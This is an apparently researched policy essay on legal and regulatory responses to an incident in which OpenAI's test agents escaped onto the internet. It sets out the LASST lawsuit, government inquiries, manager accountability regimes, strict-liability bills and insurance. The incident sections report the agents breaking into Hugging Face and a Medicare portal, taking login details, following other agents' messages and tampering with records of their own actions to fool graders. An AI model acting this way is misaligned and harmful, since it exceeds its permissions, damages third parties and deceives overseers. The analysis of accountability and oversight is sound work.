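On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit that the agents had not attacked, sued OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco. The lawsuit is the first to test AB 316 on escaped agents. Hugging Face is not a party. According to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, Hugging Face had made a demand worth $100 million and asked for the agents' full records, but had not sued by late July.

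LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law by entering Hugging Face's systems, taking data and introducing harmful code. That law lets the owner of the affected computers or data sue, but LASST doesn't own them. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that LASST relies instead on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful and unfair business practices. To sue under that law, LASST must show that it was itself injured. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the incident.

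That is a stretch, but not hopeless. In 2023 the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue an insurer because the association had spent staff time responding to the insurer's policy, not counting time spent on the lawsuit itself. OpenAI could reply that a group like LASST briefs people about AI accidents anyway. LASST's indirect injury also fits AB 316 awkwardly, because the statute concerns harm "to the plaintiff", and the agents harmed Hugging Face much more directly than they harmed LASST.

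Knowledge may be the hardest element to prove. The security expert Marcus Hutchins points out in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that hacking a website is illegal only if someone does it knowingly. AB 316 does not help LASST here, because knowledge is something a plaintiff must prove, not a defence. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST argues both that the agents knew they had no permission and that OpenAI's people had actual knowledge or were wilfully blind.

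The argument about OpenAI's people depends on what they knew before the attack. Staff had seen agents break out onto the internet, but OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July, a week after it happened. The leaders who handled the July outage did not realise how significant the agents' messages were, although another team had seen some in May. LASST may have to persuade the court to combine what separate teams knew.

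The argument about the agents has better evidence but rests on less certain law. Some agents wrote that their conduct was out of scope and unethical. Courts often treat an employee's knowledge as the employer's, but AB 316 does not extend this rule to AI. If a judge did extend it, the agents' reasoning could become LASST's most useful evidence, even though Nguyen and Meyer would have investigators treat it as secondary.

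LASST blames the alleged hacking on OpenAI's decisions to disable safeguards and to give agents tasks they could not solve as intended. OpenAI cites those tasks as part of an explanation of the models' behaviour, while LASST treats them as the company's choice. LASST also calls OpenAI's conduct unfair, arguing that the company makes unsafe decisions and leaves others to bear the harm. That claim could succeed even if the hacking claim fails.

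LASST wants its legal fees and a court order, not damages. The order would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation, including through its agents. It would mostly repeat existing law, though breaking a court order has its own consequences. It would not require OpenAI to monitor its tests or stop them after an alert, and after the next incident the parties would again dispute whether OpenAI had acted "knowingly". LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, hopes the order would push the whole industry to change how it develops AI.

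An OpenAI spokesperson called the incident serious but said the lawsuit was "completely without merit" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). The court appears not to have ruled as of early December 2026.

### How governments responded

Public authorities have questioned OpenAI rather than Hugging Face or the suppliers whose software the agents exploited. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues list inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general, and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida. Alabama's office sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and others asked it to preserve internal documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. These documents matter because nearly everything the public knows about OpenAI's decisions comes from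 OpenAI.

Florida has gone furthest, asking a court on 28 September, as part of its existing lawsuit, to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. Before granting this, a judge would probably want to know whether an outside overseer could have stopped the tests in June or July, but would not need to know which rewards had encouraged the agents.

OpenAI may not have had to report the incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to report critical safety incidents. Three of the four categories of incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to produce it and shows materially greater catastrophic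 risk.

When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR and Redwood later found that the agents had tampered with records of their own actions. That strengthens the case that the agents were deceptive, though OpenAI says they were targeting automatic graders and there was little sign that they tried to fool human reviewers. A reporting duty that depends on whether a model was deceptive is hard to administer, since officials may need the report to determine whether the company had to file it.

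In Australia, the main complaint was that the government did not learn until September that an OpenAI agent had broken into a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system, in June. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Only people at OpenAI could have told the government sooner, whatever made the agent enter the portal.

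### Finding the company and fixing the model

OpenAI and Hugging Face took about a day to establish whose agents were responsible. After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI found stolen login details among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that they matched its own findings. The explanation of why the agents did it came five weeks later. OpenAI reviewed millions of records of its models at work, while METR and Redwood received about 1,300 transcripts.

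The first day's work would nearly have settled the matter under a rule that makes developers pay for break-ins by their agents, such as the strict liability some senators have proposed. Hugging Face would still have to prove its losses, and OpenAI might argue that others were partly at fault, since the agents also exploited flaws in other companies' software and login details that users had left exposed. But no court would have to decide whether the rewards, the impossible tasks or the other agents' messages mattered most, because OpenAI was responsible for all three. Current California law is less simple to apply because of the dispute about knowledge, but a court can resolve much of that dispute using alerts and staff messages.

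Preventing another break-in is a different problem, as OpenAI's repairs showed. In early July, the security team closed the route the agents had used and removed exposed login details, and as a side effect erased the agents' messages. The team treated the problem as a fault in the service and did not change the agents' habits. Some of the agents that resumed work had trained during the weeks when they had access to messages and the internet, and by 8 July they had found new ways to get both.

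OpenAI is now training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. It could hardly have chosen this training without studying the agents' reasoning. Hiding the test's answers better would have helped little, though it seemed the obvious remedy when people thought the agents wanted to steal them.

Stopping the test on 27 June and keeping it stopped would have prevented this attack, whatever the models had learned. OpenAI now expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This works like a rebuttable presumption, with the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. The June alert was genuine, so if OpenAI had treated it as severe under this rule, the test would have stopped two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face.

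## Naming individual managers as responsible for AI risk

Before the Hugging Face break-in, separate teams at OpenAI had each seen some of the warning signs. If OpenAI had named one executive in advance as responsible for its agents' behaviour during tests, that person would have had a reason to put the warnings together, and a regulator would have known whom to question first. British driving law will assign this kind of responsibility to a company, but banking and accounting rules already assign it to individuals.

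Fining the company may not be enough, because the money comes from shareholders and the manager who took the risk may have left before the fine is imposed. Suppose the head of product at the company that sells the dosing assistant would lose a $20,000 bonus by switching the dose check back on, since clinics dislike its false alarms. The check lowers the chance of a serious overdose by 0.1. If a regulator held her responsible for an overdose, it would cost her $500,000 in fines and lost earnings. If q is the chance that she would be held responsible, the check is worth q × 0.1 × $500,000 to her, so she gains by switching it on only when q exceeds 0.4. In a company where six people could plausibly have made the decision, q may be much lower than that, and naming her beforehand raises it.

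### The British Senior Managers Regime

The United Kingdom introduced its Senior Managers Regime for banks in 2016, after a financial crisis for which few executives had been held personally responsible, and later extended it to most financial firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) run the regime. According to the FCA (2020), 69,805 people held approval for senior manager posts in May 2020.

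Before appointing a senior manager, a firm generally needs a regulator's approval and must submit a statement of responsibilities listing what that person answers for. The regulators also prescribe some responsibilities that the firm must assign to someone, so it cannot leave a risk unassigned because nobody wants it.

If the firm then breaks a rule, the regulator can look up the manager in charge of that part of the business, but it must still prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Doyle Clayton's *How senior management in regulated finance can comply with dual regulation* explains that the test is objective and depends on what a reasonable manager with the same role, responsibilities and knowledge would have done. A manager who fails it faces a fine or a ban from the industry, and the firm is not allowed to pay the fine for them.

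Parliament first chose a rebuttable presumption, which would have required the manager to prove that they took reasonable steps, but dropped it before it took effect. The regulator can therefore use the statement of responsibilities to identify whom to investigate, but must still prove carelessness.

The regulator can fine a manager without proving that the manager's failure caused a customer's loss. It has to show only that a breach occurred in the manager's area and that the manager did not take reasonable steps to avoid it. Prosecutors do have to prove causation for a separate criminal offence, which applies only when a senior manager's decision caused a bank to fail. That offence carries up to seven years in prison, but neither a prison sentence nor a fine compensates anyone.

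### How often managers pay

The FCA has investigated few managers and punished even fewer. Between 2016 and September 2020, it opened 37 investigations into individuals under the regime and its counterpart for insurers. GRIP's *One senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR* reports that only one case led to enforcement action in the first seven years. In 2018, the two regulators jointly fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower.

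The FCA's *Reference Case Number*, a reply to a freedom of information request, gives outcomes for 30 investigations into senior managers that closed between the start of 2022 and sometime in 2024. Two ended in a fine or public censure, none in a ban, and 28 in no formal action. About 70,000 people hold these posts, so roughly one in every 100,000 managers was sanctioned each year.

The low number could mean that the regime has made managers careful or that the regulator finds carelessness hard to prove. Some of the 28 had presumably taken reasonable steps. An investigation can damage a manager's career even if it ends without a sanction, so managers have more to fear than the formal penalties. But if the head of product thought she had only a 2 in 30 chance of a sanction, the dose check would be worth about $3,300 to her and she would leave it off.

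Enforcement has since picked up. The law firm Ashurst counts seven new cases against senior managers between November 2024 and July 2025, three of them against chief executives. Another firm, BCLP, describes the number of live cases in 2026 as substantial relative to the FCA's other work.

Many of these cases concern what managers did themselves, so nobody needs a statement of responsibilities to identify who was responsible. Stephenson Harwood's *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor* describes a trend towards punishing managers who fail to tell regulators important facts, and cites as part of it a second case against Staley that reached a tribunal in 2025. Of the 23 investigations into senior managers that were open when the FCA answered the request, seven were mainly about honesty and reputation, and only six were mainly about management failings or weak systems and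 controls.

The closest precedent for AI is the case of TSB, a bank that moved its customers to a new computer platform in 2018, after which many of them had trouble using their accounts. In April 2023 the PRA fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure that the bank supervised its supplier properly. The bank itself had already paid £48.65 million. The PRA could ask what Abarca had done to check that the supplier was ready, without having to decide which software fault had locked out which customer. A regulator could similarly ask a deployer's manager what they had done to check the developer of a model.

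### Reasonable steps when the software decides

It is less clear what a manager should do about software that acts by itself. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) examined AI in retail finance for the FCA. According to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026), nobody who responded to the review wanted to change the regime's model of accountability. The review says the regime discourages firms from treating fines as a price worth paying for growth. But it finds the regime under strain where an AI system acts within set limits and people only monitor it. The responsible manager may be easy to identify but have little evidence that anyone had meaningful control over the system.

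The law firm Addleshaw Goddard is less sure that it will be obvious which manager is responsible, because many people may be involved in one AI system. If a bank's lending model rejects the wrong customers, the heads of lending, technology and risk could each blame the others. A firm can avoid this by naming one of them as the person responsible for each system before using it.

Showing that a manager had control is harder, but a manager can take reasonable steps without approving every decision. They can test the system's limits, decide which alerts will stop it, and make sure somebody responds to those alerts. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts is a good example because an outsider could later check whether staff followed it. British managers still don't know what regulators will accept. A parliamentary committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of 2026 how much assurance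 it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*.

### Does a signature change behaviour?

After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the United States made executives personally accountable for company accounts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' financial reports. An executive who knowingly certifies a report that breaks the rules faces up to $1 million in fines and 10 years in prison, or up to $5 million and 20 years if they do so wilfully.

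In the summer of 2002 the American securities regulator had also ordered the heads of 947 large companies to swear that their recent accounts were accurate. The economists Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem found no detectable effect on share returns or trading when executives certified. This finding is about how investors reacted, and they may already have known which companies to trust, so it is only indirect evidence about whether executives became more honest.

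Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys studied conduct more directly, using the accounts of American companies from 1987 to 2005. Manipulation through accounting estimates rose until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and fell afterwards, while manipulation through real business decisions, such as cutting research spending to reach a profit target, increased after the Act. The Act also tightened the supervision of auditors and required companies to assess their internal controls, so the study cannot show how much of either change came from requiring executives to sign the accounts. Enron's collapse may also have frightened executives into changing their conduct, even without the Act.

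A similar shift from one kind of manipulation to another could happen with AI. An executive who must certify that tests found no dangerous abilities can comply by making the model safer or by running fewer tests. A good certificate would therefore have to cover both the tests the company ran and their results.

The PRA reported in 2020 that the great majority of firms it surveyed thought the British regime had improved individual behaviour. This is weak evidence, because the firms were answering their own regulator and the survey had no comparison group. Together with the accounting research, it makes some effect on conduct plausible, but it can't be used to estimate how many AI accidents naming a manager would prevent.

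### Four kinds of responsibility in the EU code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI spreads the responsibility across several people. Its Commitment 8 applies to systemic risks, meaning the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. DG CNECT, the European Commission's technology department, published its report on how to interpret the commitment on 28 October 2026. The report concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it considers most in need of clarification. That measure requires a company to define four responsibilities, allocate them, and describe the allocation in its safety framework. In the case of OpenAI's hacking tests, they might have worked like this:

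| Responsibility | Likely holder | Task in the hacking tests |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the board | Question the decision to resume after the July outage |
| Ownership | The head of research | Decide whether the tests continue, and manage any incident |
| Support and monitoring | A chief risk officer who does not run the research | Track the alerts and challenge the owner |
| Assurance | Internal audit or an outside assessor | Check that alerts really lead to action |

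Banks divide risk management in a similar way. The person who runs the risky work owns the risk, because that person can stop the work. Banks also have a separate risk officer, because the owner wants results too. With four responsibilities, each holder may assume another has dealt with the problem, so the company still has to write down who can halt a test.

DG CNECT's report interprets the commitment by its wording, context and purpose, and turns the result into a list of priorities and a detailed checklist. The purpose matters most if a company names someone who has no real power. The wording of Measure 8.1 alone might permit that, but Measure 8.2 requires the company to provide enough staff, money, information and computing power to those responsible. Measure 8.3 also requires the company to promote a healthy attitude to risk.

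The code sets no personal penalty for any of these people. A company can also decline to sign it and show in another way that it complies with the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Fines for breaking the Act's rules on general-purpose models fall on the company and can reach 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A head of research who ignored an alert would lose their job only if their employer chose to dismiss them.

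### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is looser still. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company should have controls on what its models can do, including some to keep them from accidentally hacking other systems. An internal team should check that the controls work, and an outside auditor should assess them independently. An independent committee of the board should receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes the problems they identify.

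The accord had no deadlines until December, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that by 31 December 2026 each will form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors' work has no deadline. The auditors will start a month before the standards are due, so at first they may have little to measure a company against except its own promises.

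The accord assigns tasks to a team, an auditor and a committee, but doesn't require a company to name one manager who answers for the result. It also sets no penalty for any of them. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that the government announced no means of enforcement, and that "morally binding" was Trump's own description. A company that falsely claimed to have kept its promises might still face a lawsuit for deception under existing consumer law, like those that several states have brought over OpenAI's safety claims.

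| System | Who is responsible | Personal penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Senior Managers Regime | Approved managers, each with a written list of duties | Fine or ban if they did not take reasonable steps |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Chief executive and finance chief | Fine or prison for knowingly certifying a bad report |
| EU code, Commitment 8 | Holders of four kinds of risk responsibility | None in the code |
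| White House Accord | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | None |

### Scapegoats, paperwork and unfilled posts

A company could name someone junior and let them take the blame, which would make the moral crumple zone official policy. If OpenAI had named the on-call staff who dealt with the June alert, it would have punished people who could advise stopping the test but perhaps not insist on it. The obvious remedy is to name only people who can stop the work and control the budget for making it safe. The British regime partly does this by applying to senior posts and judging managers by their actual role and knowledge.

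Naming only the chief executive would create the opposite problem, since nobody can follow every test in a large company. Some respondents to a government consultation on the British regime similarly warned that having too few senior posts could leave gaps or give the remaining managers too much responsibility, according to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime Consultation Response* (2026).

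The same document gives good evidence that accountability rules create paperwork. Firms complained that they had to update statements of responsibilities for temporary cover and small changes in reporting lines. The worst complaints were about a related scheme, in which firms certify every year that less senior staff are fit for their jobs. Large firms carry out thousands of these assessments, and several respondents called the certificate a formality. The government and regulators want to halve the administrative burden. A bill before Parliament would remove the certification scheme and the detailed rules on statements from statute, and leave the regulators to write their own.

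Most respondents were financial firms and their trade bodies, which would save money if the rules were cut back. Even so, they complained mainly about how often they must update and repeat documents, and naming one person per risk requires neither. An investigator would also need some of the paperwork later. For example, a dated note from the head of product explaining why the dose check is off and what will replace it helps show whether she took reasonable steps.

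Personal penalties can also give managers a reason to avoid learning about risks. If a penalty depends on knowledge, as it does under Sarbanes-Oxley's criminal provisions, an executive may be safer not knowing about a bad test result. Britain's objective legal test handles this better, because a manager who avoided information that a reasonable manager would have sought has probably failed it.

The last objection is that good people will refuse the job. Several firms told the Treasury that individual accountability deters foreign candidates, particularly Americans. They also blamed slow approvals and British rules that delay bonuses, so accountability may be only part of the reason. British firms have still filled tens of thousands of these posts. AI companies have fewer candidates to choose from, and a safety specialist might reasonably refuse a job that carries punishment for a model someone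 else insisted on releasing. Making the head of research or product answerable for that decision, as the owner of the risk, would remove much of this worry.

A reasonable-steps defence should reassure careful candidates too, but only if they can tell beforehand what counts as reasonable. A bank's finance chief can follow decades of accounting practice, whereas the head of an AI laboratory may be the first person to run a certain kind of test. Regulators could publish a short list of minimum steps, such as monitoring every test of dangerous abilities and pausing after a serious alert, and presume that a manager who took them was careful unless evidence showed otherwise. They might use the six companies' internal standards as a first draft in January, but they would have to check that the companies had not simply written down what they already do.

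## Proposals to hold frontier AI developers strictly liable

Britain's rules for senior managers depend on what counts as reasonable steps, and nobody yet knows which steps are reasonable for the most advanced AI. Strict liability for developers would remove the need to answer that question. Several American scholars and campaigners want it, at least for the worst harms, although the bill that two senators introduced after the Hugging Face break-in would not impose it. Strict liability should work well when a rich company does moderate harm, but it would do much less to prevent a catastrophe, because no company could pay for the damage.

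### Dynamite, tigers and AI

American law already imposes strict liability for activities it considers abnormally dangerous. Someone who blasts rock with dynamite or keeps a pet tiger must pay for the injuries that result, however careful they were. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts treat frontier AI development the same way.

Weil objects to negligence mainly because courts ask too narrow a question. When a driver runs someone over in an SUV, the court considers whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, a developer that ran all the usual safety tests would probably not be liable for a scam committed with its model, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. Weil argues that these tests may not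 be good enough, because nobody has solved the technical problem of making AI safe.

The Hugging Face break-in provided a concrete example for this argument. On 29 July 2026, Porcaro argued in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* that developers' own descriptions of their models fit the legal definition of an ultrahazardous activity. Developers say that their models are getting better at hacking and that safeguards will never be perfect, so some danger remains even when everyone is careful. Porcaro suggests making the company that hosts a model and the model's user jointly and severally liable. Judges and juries would not have to work out from the latest research what a careful developer would have done.

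Porcaro admits that courts usually apply this doctrine to physical injury and property damage, whereas the OpenAI agents took data. In the 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan adds two obstacles. Courts have generally refused to apply the doctrine to sellers of dangerous things, such as guns, as opposed to users. An influential summary of American tort law also excludes any activity in common use, and powerful AI models are becoming common. Legislatures don't face these obstacles, so a statute is the more likely route to strict liability.

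Victims would still have to prove causation under a strict liability statute, so it would help Hugging Face much more than the families suing over chatbots. Courts would also have to decide which harms result from what makes AI abnormally dangerous. A tiger's owner, for example, is strictly liable if the tiger bites a visitor, but perhaps not if the visitor trips over it while it is asleep.

### Whether to release a model at all

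Strict liability also affects how much of a risky activity a company undertakes, which economists call its activity level. In a hypothetical case, a developer has taken every reasonable precaution with two models and expects each to earn $200 million and cause $300 million of harm. The models differ in how much they benefit people who pay the developer nothing, such as patients whose doctors make better diagnoses.

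| | Developer's profit | Benefit to others | Expected harm | Net effect on society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | $200 million | $50 million | $300 million | −$50 million |
| Model B | $200 million | $250 million | $300 million | +$150 million |

Under negligence, a careful developer expects to pay no damages, so it releases both models, even though society would be better off without model A. Under strict liability, it would lose $100 million on either model, so it releases neither, and society goes without model B, which would have made it better off.

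Weil worries mainly about models like A, while Ramakrishnan worries mainly about models like B. Ramakrishnan argues that a general-purpose technology is especially likely to benefit people who do not pay for it. Weil answers that governments should pay developers for those benefits. A subsidy of $250 million would make model B worth releasing.

Ramakrishnan replies that a subsidy would not correct a developer's decisions about which questions its model should answer. For example, a user might ask how much of a common medicine is safe. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses the answer to harm themselves, it will train the model to refuse far too often. The subsidy would not offset this, because the developer receives it whether or not the model answers. Only a payment for each useful answer would give the developer a reason to make the model more helpful, and no government could easily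 run such a scheme.

This objection is strong against strict liability for every harm, but weaker against a rule limited to catastrophes, because almost no medical question could lead to one. Ramakrishnan anticipates a narrower rule based on dangerous abilities, and doubts that courts could decide which abilities qualify. An AI system that can attack a power grid by itself is plainly dangerous, but the ability to find flaws in complicated code is useful to both attackers and defenders. A legislature can avoid much of this difficulty by defining the harm instead of the ability.

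### A model law for catastrophes

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) did this in a bill for state legislatures to copy. A frontier developer would be strictly liable if its model did any of the following:

- killed at least 100 people
- seriously injured at least 500 people
- significantly disrupted critical infrastructure
- destroyed more than $1 billion of property

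A frontier developer is one that has carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations and controls a model capable of such harm. Frontier developers that contributed to the same model would be jointly and severally liable, and would divide the cost by causal contribution. The bill would exempt deployers, ordinary users and data suppliers, but they could still be liable under other laws, so it does not go as far as nuclear channelling. A developer could not, however, use its contracts to make them pay its share.

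The institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) explains that victims cannot prove carelessness when only a few laboratories have access to the evidence. The bill would solve that problem for a single disaster, such as an attack that cuts off a city's electricity.

The bill would be much harder to use when the harm is spread across many separate incidents. It counts all deaths that one developer's models cause within 12 months, so 100 separate suicides could qualify. But the first family to sue would have to prove that the chatbot caused 99 other deaths as well as their child's. The bill's computation threshold could also exclude a company that learned to train an equally dangerous model with fewer operations.

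An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would do nearly the opposite for almost the same disasters. It covers the death or serious injury of 100 people, $1 billion of property damage, and the use of AI to make weapons of mass destruction, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). The bill would protect a developer from liability if it had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. If a careful developer's model killed 100 people, the victims would be entitled to full compensation under the first bill and probably nothing from the developer under the second.

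### The bills in Congress

Congress has considered several weaker rules. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products, according to Hawley's office (*Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, lists strict liability among the claims the bill allows. However, Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) quotes another part of the bill that makes developers liable for a "failure to exercise reasonable care", which is negligence. A deployer could ask to be dismissed from a case if the developer is available and solvent, so the deployer would remain a defendant when the developer cannot pay.

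After the Hugging Face break-in, Hawley turned his attention to AI agents that attack computers. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he chaired a hearing on them on 30 September, having promised a bill against reckless design and reckless use. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that he and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced the bill by the next day.

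Their AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the main federal law against hacking. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and had not put reasonable safeguards in place. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage. A plaintiff could therefore sue OpenAI over its agents more easily, without proving that OpenAI meant them to break in, but the parties would still argue about what was reasonable.

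Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to go further. According to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, he proposed strict liability for serious physical injuries and deaths connected to AI cyberattacks, and a separate right to sue for other losses. That strict liability would cover a patient who died because an agent had shut down a hospital, but it would not have covered Hugging Face, which suffered no physical injury.

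Hawley's fellow Republicans on the subcommittee mostly emphasised competition with China, and the White House prefers voluntary commitments. On 7 October the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft House bill, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). None of these federal proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026.

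| Proposal | What would make a developer liable | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Unsafe products, partly without proof of fault | Introduced in the Senate in 2025 |
| Future of Life Institute's bill | Causing a catastrophe, without proof of fault | Model text for states, July 2026 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Causing a catastrophe intentionally or recklessly, or without publishing safety reports | Before the state legislature in April 2026 |
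| AI Agent Accountability Act | Lack of reasonable safeguards against hacking | Introduced in the Senate by 1 October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Harm to third parties, on easier terms than now | Draft, 7 October 2026 |

### Making negligence easier to prove

Ramakrishnan would keep negligence as the standard but help victims prove it when a model plainly malfunctions. If a model encourages a user's suicide or does something that would be a crime if a person did it, the victim could go before a jury without further evidence of carelessness. A stronger version would require the developer to prove it had been careful.

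Hugging Face would benefit from either version, because breaking into a company's servers is a crime when a person does it. OpenAI could still try to show that it had taken reasonable care, but its staff let the test continue after the June alert. Ramakrishnan's rule and strict liability would probably have the same result for an incident like this one. They differ when a careful developer's model does serious harm anyway, which is the case that worries Weil most.

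Ramakrishnan sees another advantage in making plaintiffs prove carelessness. They will look for internal warnings and rejected precautions, and the publicity can deter a company more than the damages do. The trial over the Miami Tesla crash, for example, made the driver's 23 strikeouts public. Still, Ramakrishnan does not think injured people should have to prove carelessness when a model has obviously malfunctioned.

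### Paying twice for insurance

Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could make a product safer and still leave its users worse off. Many injured people already have health insurance. If the developer is also liable, its own insurer covers the same medical bills, and the developer adds the premium to its price. For example, strict liability might add $30 a year to the price of a health app, mostly for coverage the user already has, and prevent injuries that would have cost the user $20 a year. The user would then be $10 a year worse off.

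The argument depends on how large the two amounts are. It is most convincing for small injuries to customers with good health insurance. A child with permanent brain damage loses a lifetime of earnings, which health insurance does not replace. Hugging Face was a bystander, so a lower price for OpenAI's models would have done little to compensate it for the break-in. Health insurers could also reclaim their payments from the developer and lower their premiums, although that would mean more disputes between insurers.

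### Different rules for different uses

Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, also reject a single rule. They would apply negligence, product liability, strict liability or a special statute depending on the use and the kind of harm. They think people exaggerate the difficulty of seeing inside AI systems. A court can judge whether a company behaved reasonably, or whether a design was defective, without knowing how the system reached its decision.

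If the rules vary, lawyers will argue about which one applies, as they already do over whether a chatbot is a product. These disputes could be frequent because one model can give medical advice, write code and book flights. They should be manageable if the choice of rule depends on something easy to observe, such as whether a car was driving itself or how many people died.

Even for a given use of AI, the best liability rule may change as the technology improves. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models an expert who consults an AI system before choosing between a safe action and a risky one. With probability ρ the AI is reliable and its answer is correct. Otherwise its answer is no better than a coin toss, so overall it is right with probability (1 + ρ)/2. The expert can pay to check whether the answer is reliable, and the developer can pay to raise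 ρ.

For example, a surgeon would earn $10,000 from an operation that does $100,000 of harm to the one patient in five who has a hidden condition. Without advice, the expected harm of $20,000 exceeds the fee, so a surgeon who had to pay for the harm would not operate. The AI then reports that this patient does not have the condition.

| Reliability of the AI (ρ) | Chance that this answer was a coin toss | Value of a perfect check |
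|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 29% | $2,940 |
| 0.9 | 6.5% | $650 |

If the check reveals a coin toss, the surgeon cancels the operation, which saves $10,000 on average (the expected harm minus the fee). The value of the check is this saving multiplied by the chance of a coin toss. A $1,000 check is worthwhile with the less reliable AI but not with the better one. A surgeon who is liable will make the right choice in both cases. If the developer is liable instead, the surgeon has no reason to check except concern for the patient or for their own reputation.

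But only liability gives the developer a reason to improve the AI. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the expert should be liable only while the expert's checks are essential, and that the developer should be liable once the AI is accurate enough to make those checks unnecessary. British driving law shifts responsibility in a similar way when a car is authorised to drive itself. In their model, improving the AI can also do harm, because experts may stop checking it while checks are still worthwhile.

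One possible rule would make the developer liable only if the expert using the AI checked its answer. That would give both the developer and the expert a reason to be careful, but a court would have to establish whether the expert had checked. Lawmakers would also need to know how accurate the AI was, and a statute based on that accuracy could be out of date within a few model releases.

### A loss that no company can pay

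The model of the surgeon assumes that whoever is liable can pay. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, so society should be willing to spend up to that much each year to remove the danger. But a developer worth $50 billion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only $50 million a year. Liability alone gives it no reason to spend $200 million a year on a precaution that would remove the danger.

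A company or person that cannot pay the damages is judgment-proof. Removing the need to prove fault does not solve this problem, because the developer's expected payment is $50 million even if victims are certain to win. The expected payment is the same whether the disaster costs $100 billion or $1 trillion. The prospect of losing the whole business does not increase it, since the $50 billion already includes all the profits the developer hopes to make.

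The problem can also arise on a smaller scale, as it did for anyone with an unpaid claim against Character.AI when the company went bankrupt. A developer could deliberately make the problem worse by running its most dangerous work through a subsidiary with little money. The Future of Life Institute's bill addresses this by extending liability to companies that manage the developer's work.

### Compulsory insurance

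One remedy is to require developers to carry insurance before they train or release a model. Weil supports this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, and *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) recommends it for certain uses. The Future of Life Institute's bill does not require insurance.

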